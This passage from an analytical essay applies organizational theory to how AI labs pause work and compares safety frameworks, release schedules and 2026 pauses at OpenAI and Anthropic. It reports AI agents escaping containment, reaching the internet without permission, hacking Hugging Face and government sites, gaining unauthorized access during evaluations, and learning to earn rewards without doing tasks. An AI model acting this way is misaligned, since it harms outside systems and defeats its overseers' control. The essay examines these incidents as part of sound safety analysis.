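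The four companies that scored 50% were OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. OpenAI promised to halt development at its Critical threshold but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more capable models but used weaker language about models it had already released. Meta promised to stop if its protections failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Giving xAI the same score as OpenAI seems generous, because this wording allows a shutdown more than it promises one.

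The researchers graded written commitments, so a lab with strong habits and a thin document would score badly. This seriously limits what the grades can show about the behavioral theory, which concerns what people do repeatedly. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgment and that their organization, SaferAI, had helped write G42's framework, which came third. The Anthropic policy they scored dates from May 2025, before the company made its pause commitment depend on its lead over competitors.

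A few companies committed to practicing their emergency responses. NVIDIA promised regular safety drills so that its emergency plans would be "stress-tested". Anthropic promised to develop internal procedures for incidents, including pausing training. These commitments come closer to a rehearsed stop than a general promise to halt does, though a promise to hold drills is not evidence that staff have held them.

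### Models released before their safety documents

Companies have sometimes released a model before publishing the document that was supposed to explain its risks. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, and published its model card, a summary of the model's properties and test results, about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that it had already tested the model for safety, that the release was experimental, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, as Stelling and colleagues note.

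Neither case shows that the company skipped its tests. But when a company publishes a document late, outsiders cannot check the decision while the company could still easily change it. The Gemini case also depended on which event makes publication due. If that event is "general availability", a company can give many people access to a model and call it experimental without being late by its own definition.

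A similar question arose over Claude Mythos Preview. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a post by an outside critic, alleges that Anthropic broke version 3.0 of its policy. On the critic's reading, some internal uses of a new model required the company to publish within 30 days a discussion of how the model changed its earlier risk analysis. The critic adds that early access for a small group of customers might have counted as a public deployment, which would have made the discussion due at once. One participant in the exchange about the post allowed that Anthropic might have planned a general release and then decided against it. The allegation depends on a disputed reading of the rules, which is the problem Bendor and Hammond described with vague conditions.

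### Exceptions that become the standard

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how small departures from a rule can accumulate. The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing its seven crew members, because rubber seals called O-rings failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. Vaughan concluded that managers had largely followed the safety rules, which by then allowed for damage that the original design had not. Her account contradicted a common explanation that managers had knowingly broken the rules under pressure to launch.

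Engineers first found an O-ring eroded by hot gas after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They investigated, calculated that the joint could survive worse damage, and formally accepted the risk. When later flights returned with more damage, they judged it against the damage they had already accepted. The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

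Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. People notice a departure from what they expected, review it, declare it acceptable and then use it as the baseline for judging the next one, so repeated mistakes alone do not qualify. The pattern does not require secrecy, since NASA and Thiokol documented their decisions at length. Anthropic's openness about its lapses therefore does not show that it is immune.

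Several changes at Anthropic match the early stages. The company finished tests three days late, reviewed the delay, found minimal risk and doubled the testing interval. It could not establish the sixfold buffer in one domain and amended the policy to note this. On May 14, 2025, about a week before releasing Opus 4, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company promised in 2023 to define the warning signs for its next safety level before training ASL-3 models, but that the later policy lacked the detailed tests. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had a defined and rigorous process for changing its commitments. That does not settle the matter, because Thiokol and NASA also had such a process.

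Some of these changes have reasonable explanations. A three-day delay is trivial, and thorough tests twice a year may detect more than rushed ones every quarter. The longer interval would be a case of normalization if Anthropic had excused a further delay because the earlier one had done no harm, but its log contains no record of this.

xAI provides a starker example of a standard that moved. According to Stelling and colleagues, its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyber abilities. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. xAI had not yet adopted the draft, so it broke no rule in force, and the order of events does not prove that Grok 4's results were the reason. But a company that removes a limit after its model has passed it has gone further than one that extends a deadline.

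Anthropic has also repeated some errors. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* attributes a recurring mistake in how the company trained its models to weak internal processes. This is evidence that not every lapse is isolated. It is weaker evidence of normalization, because Anthropic reported the problem as an error rather than redefining it as normal.

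Some changes have strengthened the frameworks. Anthropic added the sabotage reports and widened the channels for employees to report violations of the policy, and OpenAI tightened its requirements for Astra. The changes therefore don't amount to a steady slide toward weaker standards. The record shows repeated lapses and several standards that companies loosened after finding them hard to meet, but it does not show the growing series of accepted exceptions that Vaughan found at NASA.

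Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic because it publishes details of its changes and shortcomings. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that without a log of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a lower standard. A lab that skips a test may also have nothing to examine later, whereas Shuttle engineers could take the recovered boosters apart after each flight and measure the damage to scorched O-rings.

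## Pauses that follow failures

The lapses in Anthropic's safety routine came to light one at a time, and the company mostly dealt with them that way. Cyert and March expected firms to work like this. Their idea of problemistic search, applied to a lab, predicts what sets off a pause, how long it lasts and what ends it.

### From the shortfall to the fix

Managers start searching for a remedy only when somebody notices that a result has missed its target, so they don't search in response to a danger that nobody measures. They look first close to the symptom, as the airline that lost too many bags started in its baggage hall. If that doesn't help, they look more widely. Cyert and March thought managers would then also turn to the parts of the firm least able to defend themselves, such as a research department whose contribution to profit is hard to show. Managers stop searching at the first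 remedy that brings the result back to target.

People's hopes and training also affect where they look. In Simon and Dearborn's study, sales and manufacturing executives saw different problems in the same case.

A containment failure occurs when an AI agent gets into a system it is supposed to stay out of. Suppose a lab tolerates two such failures per thousand test runs, and one month it counts nine. It halts testing and tries remedies in the order its staff think of them.

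| Remedy | Time needed | Failures per 1,000 runs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the service where the failures happened | 1 week | 5 |
| Tighten network rules in every test environment | 2 weeks | 1.8 |
| Retrain the model to respect limits | 8 weeks | 0.2 |

The lab makes the first repair, sees that a count of five is still too high, tightens the network rules and resumes after three weeks. The earlier numerical case set the cost of delay at 4 a week, so the total for this pause is 12. Nobody works out what retraining would achieve. If the first repair had brought the count down to 1.9, the pause would have lasted one week.

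A pause lasts just as long whether a failure could disturb a few websites or cut off a city's electricity, unless managers change the target. If the count had stayed at 1.9 while engineers forecast 20 for the next model, no result would have missed its target, so no search would have begun.

### One goal at a time

Firms have several targets, and fixing one problem can make another worse. The furniture maker's managers coped by dealing with late deliveries in spring and the overfull warehouse in autumn. Cyert and March called this sequential attention, meaning that a firm pursues conflicting goals one after another.

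A lab that works this way turns to safety after an incident, then back to the next launch once it has made repairs. It can pursue both goals like this as long as it doesn't have to deal with them at the same time.

Together, the two ideas predict that pauses follow visible failures more often than they follow forecasts of danger, because a failure is a missed target and a forecast usually isn't. They also predict that a pause will last as long as the repair takes and end without managers having reconsidered whether to build such models, or how fast, because managers stop searching once the target is met and turn their attention elsewhere.

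Capability thresholds complicate the first prediction because they turn a worry about future harm into a test with a pass mark. A lab can then miss a safety target before anything has gone wrong outside the test. A pause after a bad test result therefore fits problemistic search, though it counts against the narrower claim that labs wait for accidents. It helps to compare how strongly a lab responds to bad test results and to accidents.

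### Accidents on railroads and at airlines

Most studies of aspiration levels concern profit, sales or market share, but Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin (2007) examined a safety target in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*. They tracked the accident costs of the largest American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001, compared each railroad's accident rate with its aspiration level, and asked whose experience helped reduce its accident costs.

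A railroad benefited more from its own operations and accidents when its accident rate was close to its aspiration level, and more from what had happened at other railroads when the rate moved away from that level. Baum and Dahlin concluded that firms search locally when they are near their aspiration level and more widely when they are away from it.

This supports the idea that search widens and shows that the idea can apply to safety as well as money. But the evidence is indirect, because Baum and Dahlin inferred the search from costs. They also didn't study whether railroads halted trains after an accident, which would be the closest parallel to a pause.

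In *Safe or Profitable?*, Vibha Gaba and Henrich Greve (2019) examined how airlines changed their fleets as their safety and profitability rose above or fell below their targets. They argue that when the two goals conflict, managers give priority to the one they consider more important for the firm's survival, which for airlines was safety.

That finding modifies the simple model of sequential attention, in which managers deal with whichever problem is most pressing. It also gives a reason to expect a strong reaction to a serious accident. It is much less certain that a lab's managers see a containment failure as a threat to survival, as an airline's managers see a crash.

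### OpenAI's first repair and its second

Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 followed the steps of problemistic search quite closely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and also saw cases of unauthorized internet access. The leaders who later handled the problem did not know how significant this was.

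On July 4, heavy use by agents knocked out an internal software service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. Its security team blocked a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the company restarted its cybersecurity evaluations. By July 8, agents were again communicating and reaching the internet without permission. Over the following days they broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI investigated after a security alert on July 19 and a day later connected the agents to the break-in.

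The first repair was aimed at the service that had broken down. It restored that service, so testing resumed, and the agents soon found other ways to do the same things. The May warning is better evidence for the theory than the repair itself. Agents ignoring their restrictions did not bring about a company-wide response, but an outage did bring about a repair. (A simpler explanation is that one team failed to tell another, which is still a problem that a model of a single decision-maker leaves out.)

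OpenAI widened its search after the break-in. It locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and moved staff to security and safety work. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI announced the pause on August 18 and said the purpose was to strengthen the research environments, test them against attack and extend monitoring.

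Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI continued other research, work on customer products and smaller training runs during the pause. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, saying it first wanted to validate its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended. The second condition concerns the models themselves, so it goes beyond repairing a service. OpenAI restarted the run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. On September 1 it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

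### The September pause

The next failure came on September 20, about three weeks after the restart. An agent in a training run sent questions to a public chatbot, although the agent was meant to have no access to the live internet. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the company stopped the run and then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Work would restart once OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested its defenses further.

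News outlets disagreed about what caused the pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, noted that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents, in which agents searching government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. OpenAI announced on September 25 that it was reviewing what the agents had done. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) pointed out that the company's report links the pause to the separate incident on September 20.

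A news agency text in NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives September 2 as the start of the pause, which is probably September 20 with a digit missing. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 and said the pause had lasted "11 days", as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That matches a start on September 20.

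The 11 days seem to start when OpenAI stopped one run, before the others. If it stopped the others around September 25, when it announced the decision, most of the affected work was paused for only about six days.

The September incident also tested one of the fixes OpenAI had made that summer. In August, the company had said that staff responding to its most serious alerts should pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. The affected run did not stop automatically as expected, and there was confusion about whether it should have. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The published extracts do not give the alert's priority, so the 30-minute rule may not have applied, but the delay suggests that the new routine was not yet a habit for staff.

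OpenAI added two independent layers of blocking, either of which would have prevented the access. Then it had teams of AI agents attack its research environments, and it repaired the previously unknown flaws and escape routes they found before restarting. It also abandoned training of the model involved, although training had already penalized the behavior correctly.

*OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, in The Hans India, reported that OpenAI adopted a broader remedy this time, a rule barring all internet access during frontier training. Agents could practice on stored copies of web pages instead. The theory predicts a broader remedy after a nearby fix has failed, though the rule still concerned the part of the system where the trouble had appeared.

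OpenAI itself decided when the repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety organizations, had found several other weaknesses in an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The company resumed training once it had met its own conditions for safety, while it was still investigating its agents' past behavior. By late October it had informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity.

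### Anthropic's repairs before and after July

The disclosure of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic to check for incidents of its own. On July 30 it reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during evaluations run by a third party. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident from its own tests. Anthropic's investigation shows that a competitor's failure can start a search, much as a railroad may learn from another railroad's crash.

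Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, describes the response. The company paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. It also paused training for several weeks in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings where models practice tasks. It cited failures of operational security and the models' behavior. The models seemed to have explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

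The conditions for resuming resembled a list of repairs, and Anthropic restarted each activity as it finished the corresponding item. Internal evaluations resumed once Anthropic had installed better isolation and monitoring. External evaluations resumed with new rules for the organizations running them, such as checking before each evaluation that the environment has no outside connection. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by August 31, but some environments were still awaiting human review and others an improved monitoring system.

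*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, an outside commentary, similarly observes that both labs paused the parts of their work they couldn't trust until precautions were in place, and that neither stopped altogether.

Anthropic is a harder case for the theory because it had done a good deal of work before these incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. It changed the training environments and resumed training from an earlier version. By spring, it was producing environments faster than it could check them. It had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, a mistake it works hard to avoid.

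In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for roughly a month. It rebuilt the systems behind them and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. The freeze was narrower than a pause in all training, and it followed failures visible to staff but not to outsiders. The move from a local correction in February to a general overhaul in April is close to what Cyert and March described.

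Another April decision looks more like a response to a forecast. Anthropic's security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defenses. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had returned by early summer.

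Moving people to security until they reach a standard and then moving them back is a very literal example of sequential attention. But the theory suggests that a failure should come first, and Anthropic describes no break-in or outage that prompted the move. The company later acknowledged that the effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, which is where the July incidents happened.

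### Failures compared with forecasts

The counterexamples at OpenAI also show that a developer can pause without an accident. The company halted some work on Astra in August because of test results, and the model had played no part in the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). No incident prompted Anthropic's delay in November.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, describes a third, intermediate case. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused internal use and then built new tests from those failures. No outsider seems to have been harmed, but the search still began with an observed problem.

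OpenAI's published figures allow a rough comparison of the two kinds of trigger. After the company traced the July break-in, it shut down the service that ran code for training and restored it with heavy restrictions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply. After the Astra finding on August 7, computing power allocated to models of Astra's class fell by a further 59.2% within a week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

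These numbers imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the computing power in the training OpenAI analyzed, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The break-in slowed reinforcement learning as a whole, while the threshold finding mostly moved that training to other models.

The July problem affected a service that many models shared, while the August finding concerned one class of model. This explains the difference in scope more simply than the idea that OpenAI took the accident more seriously. In both cases the company restricted the part of its work where the problem had appeared. That is consistent with local search, but ordinary engineering judgment would have led to the same response.

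Counting pauses is also unreliable because a lab has a strong motive to announce a pause after a public failure, when customers and politicians want to know what it is doing, and less reason to announce one that follows a private worry. Anthropic, for example, gave its account of the April freeze in a post about the July incidents. If labs pause quietly when they foresee a danger, outsiders will see too few of those pauses and conclude too readily that only accidents lead to pauses. Outsiders also do not know how many forecasts of danger led to no pause.

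### The larger question

The prediction that labs resume without reopening the larger question needs some care, because people discussed that question widely in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asking them to pause AI development. The researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that doing capabilities research at a frontier lab was not rational for anyone under the circumstances. The blogger thezvi reported both views in August in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Thezvi did not go as far as Irving, but judged that OpenAI had no interest in an extended pause.

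OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than its existing framework. Anthropic said the world would benefit if the industry adopted, "as soon as possible", a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate its pace. It treated such coordination as separate from the decisions it could make alone.

So the question was open, but neither lab made restarting depend on the answer. The conditions OpenAI published in September concerned a gap in its controls and further testing. Anthropic's conditions concerned isolation, monitoring and the quality of training environments. Most of the work resumed once the labs had met these conditions, while the debate about the industry's pace continued. Condon also quotes OpenAI as saying that it would probably have to "hit pause" again as new issues emerged.

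This prediction fits the events of 2026 best, but outsiders have the least direct evidence for it, since managers may have discussed a longer stop in private and rejected it.

### An optimizer that learns from accidents

An optimizing developer would also often pause after an incident. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that its containment is seriously flawed. In a given quarter, sound containment has a 1% chance of failing visibly, and flawed containment has a 30% chance. Flawed containment also carries a 5% chance of a disaster that would cost the developer 1,500. A three-week repair would remove that danger and cost 12.

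Before any incident, the chance that the containment is flawed is 10%. A repair is worth 75 if there is a flaw, so its expected value is 7.5 and the lab carries on. After a failure, the chance of a flaw rises to about 77%, because failures are much more likely when the containment is flawed. The repair's expected value rises to about 58, and the lab pauses because of this new information, with the same preferences as before.

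OpenAI's explanation in September resembles this. Its argument that training was safe had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and the incident showed that this was false. OpenAI now saw any other run that relied on the same assumption as more dangerous, so it made sense to stop those runs too. Continuing after a public incident is also riskier because another incident soon afterwards would do more damage to the company's reputation. Neither the timing of a pause nor the fact that it ends with a repair can therefore distinguish the two accounts.

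An optimizer would consider remedies beyond the first acceptable one, but a lab engaged in problemistic search would not. In the example with the table, retraining would take eight more weeks and cost another 32. If it cut the chance of disaster by a further percentage point, an optimizer would retrain whenever a disaster would cost the lab more than 3,200. A lab engaged in problemistic search would resume after three weeks without looking into retraining, however much a disaster would cost.

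OpenAI's record is mixed evidence for the theory. In early July, the company restarted its evaluations after a narrow repair, although someone there had already seen signs of a wider problem. It later wrote that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. A firm that optimized using everything OpenAI knew would probably have looked further, unless it thought the signals too weak to justify the delay. In September, after closing the original gap, OpenAI attacked its own defenses, found more flaws and repaired those too. This search went further than the first symptom required, but it came after the narrower repair in July had already failed.

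## Release calendars and training schedules

Most of a lab's work follows a calendar, although OpenAI's agents broke out in July and September at times nobody had planned. Managers book computers months ahead, schedule the training run around the booking and often choose a launch date before the model is finished. How much stopping would disrupt these plans therefore depends on when a sign of danger appears.

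Researchers use the term time pacing for acting on a schedule rather than in response to events. For example, a restaurant is time-paced if it changes its menu on the first day of every season, and event-paced if it changes the menu when a supplier fails or customers stop ordering a dish.

In *Pacing Strategic Change* (1994), Connie Gersick followed a young company backed by venture capital. Its leaders used dates set in advance to judge their progress and reconsider their strategy, but on other matters they waited for a particular event. In an earlier study, *Time and Transition in Work Teams* (1988), Gersick observed eight project teams that had between a week and six months to finish. Each team kept to its first approach until about halfway to the deadline and then changed it sharply, however much work it had done by then. If AI lab teams behave similarly, a safety concern raised at the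 midpoint is more likely to change the plan than one raised in the last week.

In *The Art of Continuous Change* (1997), Shona Brown and Kathleen Eisenhardt compared computer companies that were developing several products at once. The successful ones released products at regular intervals and had a practiced way of moving people from one project to the next. The less successful ones tended to finish projects on no fixed schedule and only then work out what to do next. Releasing on a regular schedule, or time pacing, keeps departments coordinated and stops projects from drifting. But Brown and Eisenhardt were explaining commercial success in a small number of companies, and they did not examine whether the products were safe.

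A capability threshold applies when a model reaches it, whatever the date. Most labs use such thresholds but plan their launches by the calendar. The threshold and the schedule conflict when an evaluation result arrives shortly before the planned launch, or when the launch date comes before the result.

### Why stopping costs more as the launch approaches

Between training runs, few people depend on a particular date. Once managers set a launch date, the marketing department buys advertising and briefs journalists, and customers plan their own products around the new model. Engineers reserve computers to serve the expected users, and the staff who will build the next model wait for colleagues to become free. Each group plans this way because it expects the others to keep to the date. If the launch slips by two weeks, someone has to renegotiate with all of them, and they have less time to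 adjust as the launch gets closer.

Commitments under computing contracts can be large. Anthropic agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month under one set of contracts once all the capacity had arrived, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Six weeks at that rate is about $4.3 billion. But the company can use the computers for other work during a delay, such as answering customers' requests, so a six-week delay costs the difference in value between the planned use and the next best one, rather than that amount. A lab with several weeks' notice can find a better substitute than one with two days' notice.

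A lab also gives up more by abandoning a model as work on it progresses. Suppose training a model costs 30 and releasing it earns 80. The lab gives up a net 50 if it cancels before the run, but 80 if it cancels afterwards, because it has already spent the 30. The same holds for an optimizer, so the behavioral and optimizing accounts both predict that labs can stop most easily between runs.

They differ on what happens near the launch. In the numerical case, suppose the tests take five weeks but managers have set the launch for three weeks after training ends. Waiting for the full results would delay the launch by two weeks, a loss of 8 at the usual 4 a week. Suppose also that the lab could fix the problems found in the last tests, lowering the chance of disaster under a restricted release from 2% to 1.2%.

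| Option | Earnings | Chance of disaster | Target of 75 and ceiling of 3% | Expected value if L is 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release on schedule, after three weeks of tests | 80 | 2% | Passes | 50 |
| Restricted release two weeks late, after all the tests | 72 | 1.2% | Earns too little | 54 |
| Eight-week delay | 68 | 1% | Earns too little | 53 |

The optimizer waits for the results, as it would for any disaster cost between 1,000 and 2,000. Above 2,000, it prefers the longer delay. The satisficing lab launches on schedule because waiting would bring its earnings below the target, and it places no value on reducing a risk that is already under the ceiling.

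If the same two weeks had come between training runs, when a week of delay might cost only 1, earnings would have fallen from 80 to 78 and the lab could have waited. It could also have waited if managers had originally planned the launch for five weeks after training. Whoever sets the launch date therefore decides how much testing the lab has room for, usually before anyone has seen a test result.

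A lab in this position can keep the release date without skipping tests by starting on an unfinished version of the model, though the finished one may be more capable. It can also automate the tests or hire more testers, which may let it gather five weeks' worth of evidence in three. Whether the shorter testing period produces weaker evidence depends on which of these the lab has done.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

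The best outside evidence on deadlines and safety comes from drug regulation. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the agency has committed to finishing most reviews by fixed deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, 2008) examined what happened to drugs approved under this system.

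Approvals bunched up in the weeks before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later carrying the agency's most serious warning. If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, odds 5.5 times as high would mean a withdrawal rate of about 10%. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

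FDA staff replied that the researchers had made errors in the records of some drugs and that the link was not reliable once these were corrected. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data and maintained that a link remained. In a later paper with different co-authors, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. The later paper supports the general finding, though it shares a researcher with the original study, and the exact figures from 2008 deserve little weight.

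A drug with unclear safety data may also take longer to review, and so be approved near the deadline even if the deadline itself does no harm. The 2008 comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, which counts somewhat against this explanation. The 2012 paper suggests that deadlines could do harm by cutting short the discussion at the end of a review.

Drug reviewers work to a deadline that somebody else sets, and they earn nothing from the drug. A lab sets its own launch date and can move it, which should make the date less binding, but it also gains from launching, which should make it more reluctant to wait. The drug evidence shows that careful professionals may decide differently when a date is close, but not which of these differences matters more.

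### How quickly labs replace one another's models

Labs have overtaken one another often enough for a delay of a few weeks to matter. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026, with the median lead lasting about seven weeks. At that pace, the eight-week delay in the numerical case would be longer than a typical lead.

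Rivals sometimes launch on the same day, as Anthropic and OpenAI did on February 5, 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Either company could have chosen the date because of what it had heard about the other's plans, though neither could have built its model in response to that day's launch. Anthropic found it hard to rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached a research-automation threshold, but the shared release date is not evidence that the company hurried that judgment.

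Frequent releases can also make it easier to hold a model back. A lab that launches every two years has nothing new to sell for a long time if it misses a launch, while one that launches every two months can move an unready model to the next slot or skip it. OpenAI already had a recent model on sale when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But a delayed model loses value quickly when competitors keep improving theirs, so the lab has reason to drop it or rush it out, and less reason to study it at length.

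### Short tests at OpenAI

The clearest reported case of a safety test rushed to meet a launch date is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The release was an early trial of the company's Preparedness Framework, published in draft the previous December. Pranshu Verma, Nitasha Tiku and Cat Zakrzewski (2024), in the Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*, reported that staff felt pressed to rush the new tests to meet a date chosen by the company's leaders. Staff carried out the tests in a single week. According to one employee, the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch.

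OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but agreed that the schedule had been tight and said the company was rethinking its approach. In both sides' accounts, the company set the launch date first and fitted the tests in before it, which is time pacing. They disagreed mainly about the effect of that schedule. Neither account establishes that a longer test would have found anything, and GPT-4o was below the level of danger at which the framework would have forbidden a release.

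A year later, outside testers were making the same complaint. Cristina Criddle (2025) reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that staff and outside groups had recently been given only days to evaluate new models, compared with months previously. A person who tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023 said they had six months to do so, and that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers had less than a week for o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025.

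OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could reasonably explain part of the change, but it helps most with dangers testers have already thought of, and the GPT-4 tester's example was about abilities that people found by spending time with the model.

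METR also wrote that it had tested o3 for a relatively short time with simple tools, and that more effort to draw out the model's abilities would probably raise its scores. A compressed schedule therefore makes a model less likely to score high enough to reach its threshold.

These reports concern the years before OpenAI's 2026 pauses and rely heavily on people who were unhappy with the company. The last dispute of this kind, over GPT-5.2 during the December 2025 "code red", was reportedly about quality rather than safety. OpenAI showed by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra that it can change its release plans because of a test result, at least when it gets the result in time.

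### What Anthropic announced on November 30

Anthropic's delay in the autumn of 2026 came at the start of the schedule, before a training run had begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the delay as a voluntary first step toward the laws he was proposing. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he thought developers had to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely.

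The run was pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the relevant paragraph of the essay. Anthropic had decided that it needed better alignment and security to train its next generation of models, so it moved the start of pretraining "by at least six weeks, from November to January", mainly to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident, and no credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

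Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic will wait past January to start pretraining if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. Amodei added in a footnote that smaller research projects were continuing and would let the company recover some, but far from all, of the lost time. Anthropic was also moving staff from model-building to safety and security work.

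Amodei also announced that after training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The aim is to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors without human guidance. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei called the rule an experiment, and he wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

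The 14-day waiting period is time-paced, and the training delay is at least partly event-paced. The wait ends after 14 days whatever anyone has found out about the model. Under this rule, the lab in the numerical case would start using its model for capability research three weeks before completing its five weeks of tests. A fixed wait is easy to understand and hard to argue away, and it gives staff time to notice problems, but it doesn't oblige them to look for any or to stop if they find one. In his proposals for legislation, Amodei also supports blocking the training or deployment of models that reach capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, which would be an event-paced rule.

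### Whether Anthropic also paused releases

News reports differed on which activity Anthropic had stopped. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, described only the training delay. Nolan's headline referred to a paused release, but the article described later training. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) began by describing the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release.

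The essay passages Johnson quotes clear up most of the confusion. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, and that this had delayed some launches. He also wrote that the company had limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Anthropic had therefore restricted release, internal use and pretraining, and the six weeks applied only to pretraining. The release pause had no end date and applied to models that already existed.

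It is less clear which models the release pause covered. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Scripps News, carrying a CNN report, said that general releases of new advanced models were paused and that new models had kept coming out in recent months. Both statements can be true if the pause began after November 9 or applied only to models more capable than the ones Anthropic had already released. Anthropic did not withdraw anything already on sale.

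### Restraint, the calendar, or both

Anthropic had already disclosed a training delay on October 26, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The company said it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to strengthen safeguards against the theft of weights and intellectual property, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. NDTV describes this as a pause in training, but it is very probably the delay Amodei announced on November 30, which was to a run that had not begun.

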